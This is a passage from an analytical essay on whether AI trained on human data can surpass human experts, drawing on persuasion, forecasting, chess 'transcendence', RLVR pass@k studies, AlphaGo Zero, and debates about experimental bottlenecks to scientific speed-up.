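| Best performers from an earlier persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them came back and spent eight more hours with a coaching tool that showed how much each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. When the researchers estimated a separate score for each persuader, the highest was 9.9.

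The AI lost its whole lead in persuasion when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the length and speed of the human debaters' messages. It then tied with the coached debaters (the difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way). Without the limits, the AI answered within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a typical conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

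A sceptic can fairly attribute this win to fast typing, since someone who can send only 54 words at a time has a lower ceiling than someone who can send 294. The tie doesn't show that the debaters had reached that lower ceiling, because a better persuader might do more with 54 words than either side did. Even if debaters could type instantly, they would still have to think of 37 relevant claims in a short conversation, and I doubt that many could.

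The result also doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction, because agreeing with a policy isn't acting against your own interests. The fourth experiment came a little closer. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. But participants may have wanted to give that money, in which case they weren't acting against their own interests either.

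Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision made after about four and a half months. Friends, doctors and politicians whom people already trust might do better than strangers in a chat window. So trained people were well below the ceiling for changing a stranger's stated opinion by text, but nobody has measured how far below the ceiling they are for changing how people live.

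#### Forecasting

Bots have caught up with professional human forecasters, but it's less clear that they have overtaken them. Metaculus ran a tournament from January to April 2026 in which ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. The bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. The bot team's average score against the professionals was −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the score was −20.03. If the professionals gave the true outcome of a yes-or-no question an 80 per cent chance, a score of −20.03 would correspond to the bots giving it about 65 per cent, and −1.25 to about 79 per cent.

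Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Earlier that year, Metaculus had projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025 the best model was still clearly behind, with an average squared error of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters, according to its report *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of those systems ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets.

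Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. It added that an earlier model had practically copied the market prices it was shown, and that nobody had checked whether the new leading models were doing the same. These are good objections, even though the company has a commercial interest in making them, and the institute admits that its comparison with 2024 gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had almost disappeared by the spring.

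In September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Luck plays a large part in any single contest, and entrants differ in which questions they answer and how much effort they make. AI may also be weaker on harder kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still expect superforecasters to be better than AI at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

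*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, counts Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions as already false or soon to be. For forecasting, the evidence supports at most "soon to be". Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, and a tie is consistent both with that prediction and with a ceiling far above people and AI.

#### How much room forecasters have left

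It is hard to measure how far people stand below the ceiling because nobody knows the best possible score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that we can rank forecasters against each other, but a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were.

A forecaster's Brier score on yes-or-no questions is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts Metaculus's professionals at about 0.12. That score alone doesn't show how close they are to the ceiling, because if an event has a true chance p given the available information, the best expected score is p(1 − p). If every question had a true chance of about 14 or 86 per cent, a perfect forecaster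 would expect to score 0.12 too. If an ideal reasoner could have got to 5 or 95 per cent on every question, it would expect to score 0.0475, and the professionals would have a lot of room to improve.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses Daniel Reeves's argument that people stand only a little below the ceiling. In a 2010 study, Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for American football and 6 per cent for film takings. Alexander answers that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to make games unpredictable, and that the simple models already included the most useful facts. In the football data, moving from the model to the market improved predictions half as much as learning how good the two teams were.

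Alexander then guesses where the ceiling is, on a scale where professionals score about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models, it would stop at 56. If the gap is like the one between human and machine chess, it would stop at about 85. He estimates that if a market put an event at 50 per cent and it then happened, the first AI would have put it at 54 per cent on average and the second at 62. He admits that the analogies are loose, and he gives only 70 per cent odds that AI will get far beyond top people at all. Even the smaller gain could be worth a lot to someone who makes many bets, like Kelly's gambler.

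### Sorting the fields

Sotala looks for the features that make a field easy or hard to master. He starts with the psychologist James Shanteau, who in 1992 listed professions whose experts perform well, such as chess masters, astronomers and weather forecasters, and others whose experts perform badly, such as parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. People in the first group face similar tasks repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, while an intelligence analyst may never find out.

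Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein added a second condition, which they called validity. A field has high validity if there are stable links between what people can observe and what happens next. Without such links, practice doesn't help. They thought medicine and firefighting had fairly high validity, while long-term political forecasts and the prices of individual stocks had almost none.

Experts may perform poorly because the field has no validity, in which case the ceiling is low and a machine will do badly too, or because they get too little feedback to learn the links that exist, in which case there may be a lot of room to improve. Sotala adds that validity depends on the observer. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, though the weather was just as orderly then.

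He also gives reasons to expect room for improvement even where experts do well. People can usually keep track of only about three causes and six steps when imagining how a situation will develop, while computer models can handle thousands of variables. It would also be a coincidence if biological limits such as the width of the birth canal had stopped human intelligence just where more of it would no longer be useful. These arguments make room for improvement plausible in general, but they don't show that it exists in any particular field.

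The table applies Sotala's distinctions to the cases above and a few others. "Large" means someone has since got much more out of information that experts already had. "Small" means people already play perfectly or the field offers almost no usable clues. The labels are judgements, and a single good experiment could change them.

| Field | Headroom | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Small | People can already play perfectly |
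| Prices of single shares, from public information | Small | Almost no validity, according to Kahneman and Klein |
| Mathematics | Large | Needs no new observations, and open problems keep turning out to be solvable |
| Finding security flaws in public software | Large | Needs little contact with the world, and the Shellshock flaw went unnoticed for 25 years |
| Protein shapes from sequences | Large before 2020 | AlphaFold cut the typical error by about two-thirds with public data |
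| A patient's sex from a retinal photograph | Large | Doctors didn't know the information was there |
| Changing strangers' opinions by text | Large at first | AI beat coached champions by about four points, but only tied at human speed |
| Changing behaviour for months | Unknown | Hackenburg and colleagues found no lasting effect on donations |
| Clinical judgement from a case file | Unknown, but above zero | Simple formulas beat clinicians by a modest margin |
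| Political events within a few months | Unknown | Bots and professionals are about level |
| Political events many years ahead | Unknown, perhaps small | Experts did no better than newspaper readers |
| New physics from existing data | Unknown | Some questions need new experiments |

Share prices are a special case, because thousands of traders are paid to find unused information, and their trades build it into the price. This leaves an individual little room to do better. Few people search medical journals or old mathematics papers nearly as hard, and Swanson and the chatbots found answers there that had been in print for years.

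## Judging whether a machine taught by people can pass them

AlphaFold and the retina network learned mostly from measurements, but a language model learns mainly from what people have written. The claim that a machine inherits its teachers' limits is most convincing for language models. People record only what they have noticed and thought worth writing down, and they describe it in human categories. If no doctor has noticed a symptom, no textbook mentions it, and a model trained on every textbook won't have learned about it. Developers also train these models to continue human text as accurately as possible, so a model that corrected the mistakes in that text would score worse than one that repeated them.

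The supply of text is also finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), written for Epoch AI, compared the growth of training sets with the stock of public human text and projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The 2024 revision put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of three. If trends continued, training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained models on more text than is optimal for their size.

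Running out of new text would not leave a model at the level of any one person. Someone who read eight hours a day for sixty years would read roughly 3.5 billion tokens. The stock of text is about 85,000 times as large, though much of it is repetitive or worthless.

Text also contains patterns that its writers neither intended nor noticed. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace worked out who had written twelve disputed essays in *The Federalist*, a series from the 1780s that argued for the American constitution. Alexander Hamilton used the word "upon" about three times in every thousand words, while James Madison hardly ever did. Counts of such words indicated that Madison had written all twelve essays.

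By the data-processing inequality, a model can't extract information that the records it learns from don't contain. But together those records contain far more than any person has read or worked out.

### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 0.6³ = 21.6 per cent of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2 per cent of the time, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if the judges all make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same bad textbook, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time.

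A machine can get a similar gain from a single teacher. The doctor in the first patient-file example, whose hunches usually favoured A, was right 68 times in a hundred, and a machine that copied those hunches would do no better. A machine that always gave the doctor's most common diagnosis would reach the ceiling of 80 without knowing anything the doctor didn't. This works only if that diagnosis is right for most patients. If the doctor's hunches favoured B for 60 patients in a hundred, the doctor would be right 44 times and the machine only 20.

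A setting called temperature controls how a language model chooses the next token. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each possible token with the probability it has estimated for that token. At temperatures near zero, it almost always picks the most likely one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. One model learned only from players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. Each then played 300 games against weaker settings of Stockfish, and lost any game in which it couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts.

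With the temperature near zero, the first two models reached a rating of about 1,500, well above anyone they had learned from. The third did not surpass its teachers. At a temperature of 1, none of the three did. Zhang and colleagues had predicted this, because a perfect copy of a mixture of players gets the average of their results, which can't be better than the best player's.

The gain came from avoiding blunders. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often find good moves and then blunder, each in a different way, so the move they choose most often in a position is better than their average move. Zhang and colleagues found less variety among the players rated up to 1,500, which may be why the third model gained nothing. They also warn that their result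 isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. A rating of 1,500 is far below Carlsen's, and averaging can't remove a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

### Combining what different people know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this averaging "skill denoising" and add two other ways for a model to outperform all its sources. They tested all three by training models on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about fictional people and places. Because the facts were made up, no model could have known them beforehand.

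In the denoising test, a hundred experts each knew only 20 per cent of the facts and wrote false statements about the rest. The model still answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly. Most experts were wrong about any given fact, but their errors differed, so the true answer was usually the most common one.

In "skill selection", the experts specialise. Some of Abreu and colleagues' experts knew only 1 per cent of the facts, but a model that learned from enough of them could get nearly everything right. This requires people to write mostly about what they know. A model can learn law from lawyers and cryptography from cryptographers, and at best it matches the leading specialist in every field. But if most of the text on a subject comes from people who share a misconception, the model will learn it too.

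"Skill generalization" is the most interesting case, because no single expert knows the answer. One expert might know who wrote a certain book and another where that writer was born, but neither could say where the book's author was born. Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis had this structure. Abreu and colleagues' model had learned nearly all the separate facts but answered only 34 per cent of the combined questions correctly, against 20 per cent for a crude method based on which words occur together. It answered more than 60 per cent correctly when it wrote down the intermediate step first.

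So a model can contain both facts needed for a discovery and still fail to connect them. The test also made the task easier by supplying the question. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, and someone or something has to decide which are worth combining. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out the discovery of entirely new skills.

### Prediction and imitation

Training a model on human text might push it to become more capable than the people who wrote the text. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, the internet probably contains a list that gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Whoever wrote it only had to multiply, but a model would have to factorise the product to predict the primes, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for very large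 numbers on an ordinary computer. Similarly, a chemist writes the results section of a paper after seeing the experiment, but a model has to predict the results from the text that comes before them.

Yudkowsky also claimed that the training task is harder than being a human. Commenters objected that being a human has no natural top score either, since a more intelligent person would do better at most of what people try to do. Yudkowsky's defenders settled on the more modest reading that the task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level, and his critics mostly accepted this.

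But a task can reward an ability without producing it. Yudkowsky himself doesn't expect GPT models to factorise large numbers. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models are better than people at guessing the next token. Those models could barely hold a conversation, so a machine can predict text much better than people do while being much worse than them at nearly everything else.

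We also can't infer what a trained system can do from the task it was trained on. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay from Astral Codex Ten, argues that people are predictors in the same sense as language models, except that people predict what their senses will register next. Getting a model to use what it has learned is a more practical problem. A model that could predict a beginner's blunders perfectly would play those blunders if asked to continue the beginner's game. To get better moves from it, developers have to reward something other than accurate prediction.

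### Learning from results

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without any human games. It began with the rules and a neural network that made random guesses. For each position, the network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning, and the program used these guesses to search ahead and choose a move. The program played against itself, and the rules determined who won each game. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search had favoured and the game's result. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

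After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a similar network on games between human experts. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. In Go, learning from human games had limited the program that imitated them, and a program that learned from the results of its own games got past that limit.

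Go is an unusually favourable case. The rules are known exactly, a program can easily play millions of games, and the winner is always clear. As Tangerine notes in *Limits to Learning*, people can't simulate the rest of the world so perfectly. The skill is also narrow. A researcher interviewed by the University of Edinburgh described a model that had learned chess and then played Go no better than an untrained one.

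Even within Go, a program learns little about positions that its own games rarely reach. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a superhuman program that had also learned by playing itself. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games, mainly by attacking ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo wrongly rated as safe. Strong amateurs could learn the same attack and beat KataGo with it.

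David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Rich Sutton want to extend this way of learning beyond Go. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the effects of their own actions over long periods. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate, for example, and a teaching assistant from exam results. They contrast this with asking an expert to mark a plan before anyone has tried it. A machine that learns from such marks can't discover a plan that is better than the expert realises, because the expert will give it a low mark.

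The essay's best example outside games is AlphaProof, another DeepMind system. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written and then generated about 100 million more, while a program checked each step. Mathematics shares Go's main advantage, since a computer can check a formal proof without knowing more about the world. The essay offers much less evidence for fields like health and education, where a system would have to act on real people to learn anything.

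### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers already train language models on results, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a maths or programming problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This clearly raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

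The disagreement turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt has a chance p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a test has two problems, and training changes a model's chance of solving each one as follows.

| | Problem 1, one attempt | Problem 2, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
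|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as likely to be right on a single attempt. But with enough attempts, the original, or "base", model can solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only one.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On another, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made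 good answers more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions did expand what a model could solve.

With hundreds of attempts, a model may sometimes reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read a base model's reasoning on 25 hard problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reached a different result. It counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and the trained model then did better than the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Neither check is conclusive, because the first covered few problems and the second relied on another language model to judge the reasoning.

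Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100 per cent. More training on it can't raise the figure but can make the model's solutions less varied, so that it loses rare solutions to other problems. In one experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent and cut pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6.

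The same kind of training let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, their model solved more problems on difficult tests within 256 attempts than the base model did. This is good evidence that training can extend a model's range in practice, but it doesn't prove that the base model could never have solved those problems. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time.

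Under common training methods, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, because each attempt is scored against the group's average and every score is therefore zero. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this with worked solutions from a teacher. They used about twenty problems in each of three rounds, all near the limit of what the model could solve, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models', while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by half a point.

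This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding, because the new solutions came from outside the model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise argues that ordinary reinforcement learning only redistributes probability among solutions a model already produces, while a teacher or a separate search can add others. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) gives narrower support for this view, finding that training changed what models wrote but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally.

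The order of training may explain some of the conflicting results. According to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), when a model had already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only made it more reliable. Applying reinforcement learning directly to a model trained only to predict text raised both pass@1 and pass@32. But 32 attempts may be too few to detect the crossing that Yue and colleagues reported.

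A model may also gain abilities by combining old ones. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, as in 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. The models could then solve puzzles with more numbers and with arrangements of steps they had never practised, although some arrangements remained difficult. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters got 69 per cent right, against 40 per cent after the usual training on single problems. Whether this is a new ability depends partly on the definition, but many human inventions also combine familiar parts in new ways.

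Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the limit they propose is what a base model can do in hundreds of attempts. Nobody has shown that this limit is close to what the best person can do, and the base model has learned from far more people than any student could. A model that gives one correct answer in 256 attempts is of little practical use unless someone can identify it. Making the correct answer the usual one greatly increases the model's practical intelligence, whether or not the ability is new. The rise in mathematics scores since 2025 doesn't settle the dispute, because better base models and longer training could both have contributed.

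### Where nobody can check the answer

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and for many important tasks no program can provide one. A computer can check a formal proof, but not a plan to reduce poverty or an explanation of why a war began. Even in mathematics, as *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) points out, the reward usually depends only on the final answer. A model that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning still gets the full reward, and may then reason badly about problems whose answers nobody can check.

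Developers can ask people to judge a machine's attempts, or train another model to imitate those judges. The machine then learns what the judges approve of, including any errors they share. The claim that machines inherit human limits is strongest in this case, and averaging over more judges won't correct errors they all share.

People can often recognise a better answer than they could have produced. When a machine suggests a rare illness, a doctor who would never have thought of it may see at once that it fits all the symptoms. A machine that learns from such judgements can become better than the doctors at finding diagnoses, as long as they can recognise a good one. But if two treatments look equally sensible to every doctor, only the patients' recovery can show which is better.

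## Estimating how fast new knowledge can be won

It may take years to find out which patients recover. How quickly a discovery can be made depends on how many such waits it requires, how long each lasts, and how many can happen at the same time.

In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues that people who expect a sudden explosion of progress overlook the waiting that progress requires. He coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem without further work in the world. The essay criticizes a scenario popular among singularity enthusiasts, in which a smarter-than-human machine takes over the internet's spare computing power, works out within hours how artificial proteins fold, and emails orders to laboratories that make them. Two days later it has the parts of a tiny device that assembles itself. Kelly predicts that if such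 a machine appeared in 2045, "not much" would happen the next day.

He accepts that the machine is possible and thinks it may well arrive before 2045. But he objects that nobody has yet made the measurements that would explain how cells age, and that most experiments on living things take days, months or years. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) he adds that simulations wouldn't remove the wait. A simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and researchers can only find out whether the omission matters by checking the simulation against the real thing at the real thing's speed.

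This is a good argument against instant progress, but researchers don't have to check every prediction separately. Once they have tested a simulation on enough cases, they can rely on it for similar ones. Part of the scenario that Kelly mocked has come true, since AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without a new experiment for each protein. But DeepMind took years to build it, not hours, and predicting a protein's shape falls far short of designing a device that assembles itself.

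The investor Clifford Sosin makes a similar case in his essay "Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That". According to Sébastien's summary in *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, Sosin thinks reasoning fills the gaps between known facts. He expects AI to advance quickly in law, programming and mathematics, where the facts are known and the rules are consistent. In biology, materials and economies, he thinks reasoning can't replace testing, because only the universe could perfectly simulate itself. He still expects AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution, though not overnight.

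Sosin is probably right that some fields need more testing than others. But the argument about perfect simulation is weak, because useful predictions rarely need one. AlphaFold predicts most protein shapes roughly correctly without tracking every atom as the protein folds. It also succeeded in biology, which Sosin places among the fields where reasoning should help least.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

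In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tries to estimate how much faster science could go. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He then asks what economists would call the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more intelligence would add while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei lists five things that could similarly hold back a very intelligent AI:

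- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few collider results to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them much better.
- People impose constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials.
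- Physical laws limit, for example, how many transistors fit on a chip.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. It might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers can now learn only from live animals, or help to build a bigger collider. He guesses that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work on the first attempt.

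To make discovery ten times faster, a machine may have to cut the time scientists spend waiting for experiments as well as the time they spend thinking. Suppose, using invented figures, that a discovery now takes ten years, of which scientists spend six thinking and four waiting for experiments. If a machine cuts the thinking to almost nothing, the discovery still takes about four years, which is only about 2.5 times as fast. To finish in one year, the machine must also cut the waiting by about three-quarters. It could do this by needing fewer experiments, running more at once or making each one faster.

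Amodei thinks this is realistic because a few discoveries, roughly one a year, arguably drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools, such as CRISPR, which lets scientists edit genes. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. He also believes scientists could have made many of them years earlier, and that most don't depend on each other, so AI could pursue them at the same time.

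The evidence is weaker than Amodei suggests. Successful scientists also attract more money and better students, which could explain why the same names recur. He says people took 25 years to realise that CRISPR, a bacterial immune system known since the 1980s, could edit genes. But the Japanese researchers who reported the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 didn't know what they were for. Nobody proposed that they were part of an immune system until 2005, and showing how that system cuts DNA took several more years of experiments. Still, the 2005 proposal came from comparing bacterial DNA with public records of virus genes. A better reasoner might have made it as soon as the records were good enough, though the experiments would still have taken time.

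Amodei also expects faster clinical trials, because he blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work. By the usual sample-size formula, a drug that raised the cure rate from 50 to 90 per cent would need only about 17 patients per group, compared with 1,560 for a rise to 55 per cent. He points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. But researchers may still need thousands of patients to find rare side effects, even when a drug's benefit is large.

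*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that Amodei underestimates much smarter AI. Amodei, who runs a company that sells AI, expects AI to improve itself but thinks other bottlenecks will limit how much this speeds up science. The reply asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of those bottlenecks. Nobody can be confident of that, but Amodei doesn't claim the bottlenecks are permanent. Both sides are guessing how quickly AI could get around them, and Amodei calls his own figures guesses.

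Biology depends partly on particular facts, such as which animals evolved, that can't be worked out from the laws of physics alone. This is a problem for the more radical objection that the known laws fit on a page, so an ideal reasoner could work out biology from them.

### Luuk's model of search

Luuk turned the argument about slow experiments into a mathematical model. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses and tests them one at a time. A fraction r of them are productive, meaning that a test would lead to progress. The agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, it picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random from the whole pool, and is right with probability r. Its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore

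π = β + (1 − β)r

If 5 per cent of the hypotheses are productive, a strong agent with β = 0.9 and a weak one with β = 0.1 compare like this:

- strong agent: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905
- weak agent: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145
- speed-up: 0.905 ÷ 0.145 ≈ 6.2

The strong agent needs about 1.1 tests per success and the weak one about 6.9. If every hypothesis were productive, both would succeed every time and the strong agent would have no advantage. As productive hypotheses get rarer, the strong agent's speed-up rises towards 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 but never exceeds it.

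Luuk then ran simulations with 100 real hypotheses and, in most cases, duds that could never lead to a discovery. Some hypotheses became testable only after the agent had confirmed others, just as Archimedes could not have tested relativity. The table shows how long the agent took, on average over 100 runs, to make every discovery within its reach.

| Setting | Time per test | Weak agent | Strong agent | Speed-up |
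|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known at the start, no duds | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| 70% known, three duds per real hypothesis | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| 10% known, nine duds, digital | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| 10% known, nine duds, physical | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |

The last two speed-ups are above 6.2, probably because the productive share doesn't stay at 5 per cent. Towards the end of a run, one or two productive hypotheses may be left among hundreds of duds, which pushes the ratio towards 9. Intelligence helps most when there are many duds to avoid, as the first two rows show: adding duds hardly slowed the strong agent but made the weak one take more than four times as long.

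An "oracle" with β = 1, which never picks a dud while a productive hypothesis is available, needed 902 time units in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk concludes that slow experiments set a floor under the time any agent needs. But this gap mostly repeats an assumption. Luuk set the physical test at 100 time units and the digital one at 1, and the oracle ran about nine tests in each case. (The physical problem was also harder in another way, because its hypotheses depended more on each other.)

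A speed-up of 8.9 is also substantial. If one time unit is a day, the weak agent in the physical setting takes 24 years and the strong agent takes 2.7 years.

#### Where the cap comes from

The cap of 9 follows from defining intelligence as a probability. Since β can't exceed 1, no agent can be more than ten times as fast as one with β = 0.1. But Luuk chose 0.1 to represent ordinary intelligence, and nobody has measured β for real scientists. If theirs were 0.01, an agent with β = 0.9 could be up to 90 times as fast. If it were 0.001, the cap would be 900, and the cap grows without limit as the weaker agent's β approaches zero.

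An agent gets close to a high cap only if productive hypotheses are very rare. With r fixed at 0.05, an agent that picks at random succeeds once in twenty tests, so no other agent can be more than twenty times as fast. But in some fields productive hypotheses are much rarer. Luuk cites an estimate of about 10³³ possible drug-like molecules. If one molecule in a million were useful for some purpose, a random picker would need about a million tests to find one, while an agent with β = 0.9 would need only 1.1.

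No real agent could do that without already knowing a great deal about which molecules work. Luuk admits that the oracle is unrealistic for this reason, but the strong agent has the same advantage nine times out of ten, so in this respect the model overstates how much intelligence helps.

The simulation is too strict in holding the length of a test fixed. Luuk defends this by saying that a faster method is itself a hypothesis that someone has to test. That is true, but they only have to test it once. Suppose a project needs ten tests in a row, each taking 100 days. An agent that first spends 300 days developing and checking a ten-day method will finish after 400 days instead of 1,000. Luuk concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster, and that the simulation leaves this out.

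Luuk also argues that reasoning alone doesn't produce knowledge about the physical world. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but nobody detected it until 2012. Such delays matter less for practical intelligence, because an agent can often act on a probable conclusion before anyone has confirmed it. Doctors do this when they start treatment before all the test results are back.

### Choosing better experiments

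The model also assumes that each test examines only one hypothesis, but a well-designed test can examine many. Suppose one of 1,000 bottles contains a poison, and a test that takes a week can detect even a trace of it. Testing the bottles one at a time could take 999 tests, and would take about 500 on average. Instead, the tester can mix a drop from each of 500 bottles and test the mixture. The result shows which half contains the poison, and the tester can then split that half in the same way. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. No plan can guarantee success with nine yes-or-no tests, since they have only 512 possible sets of results.

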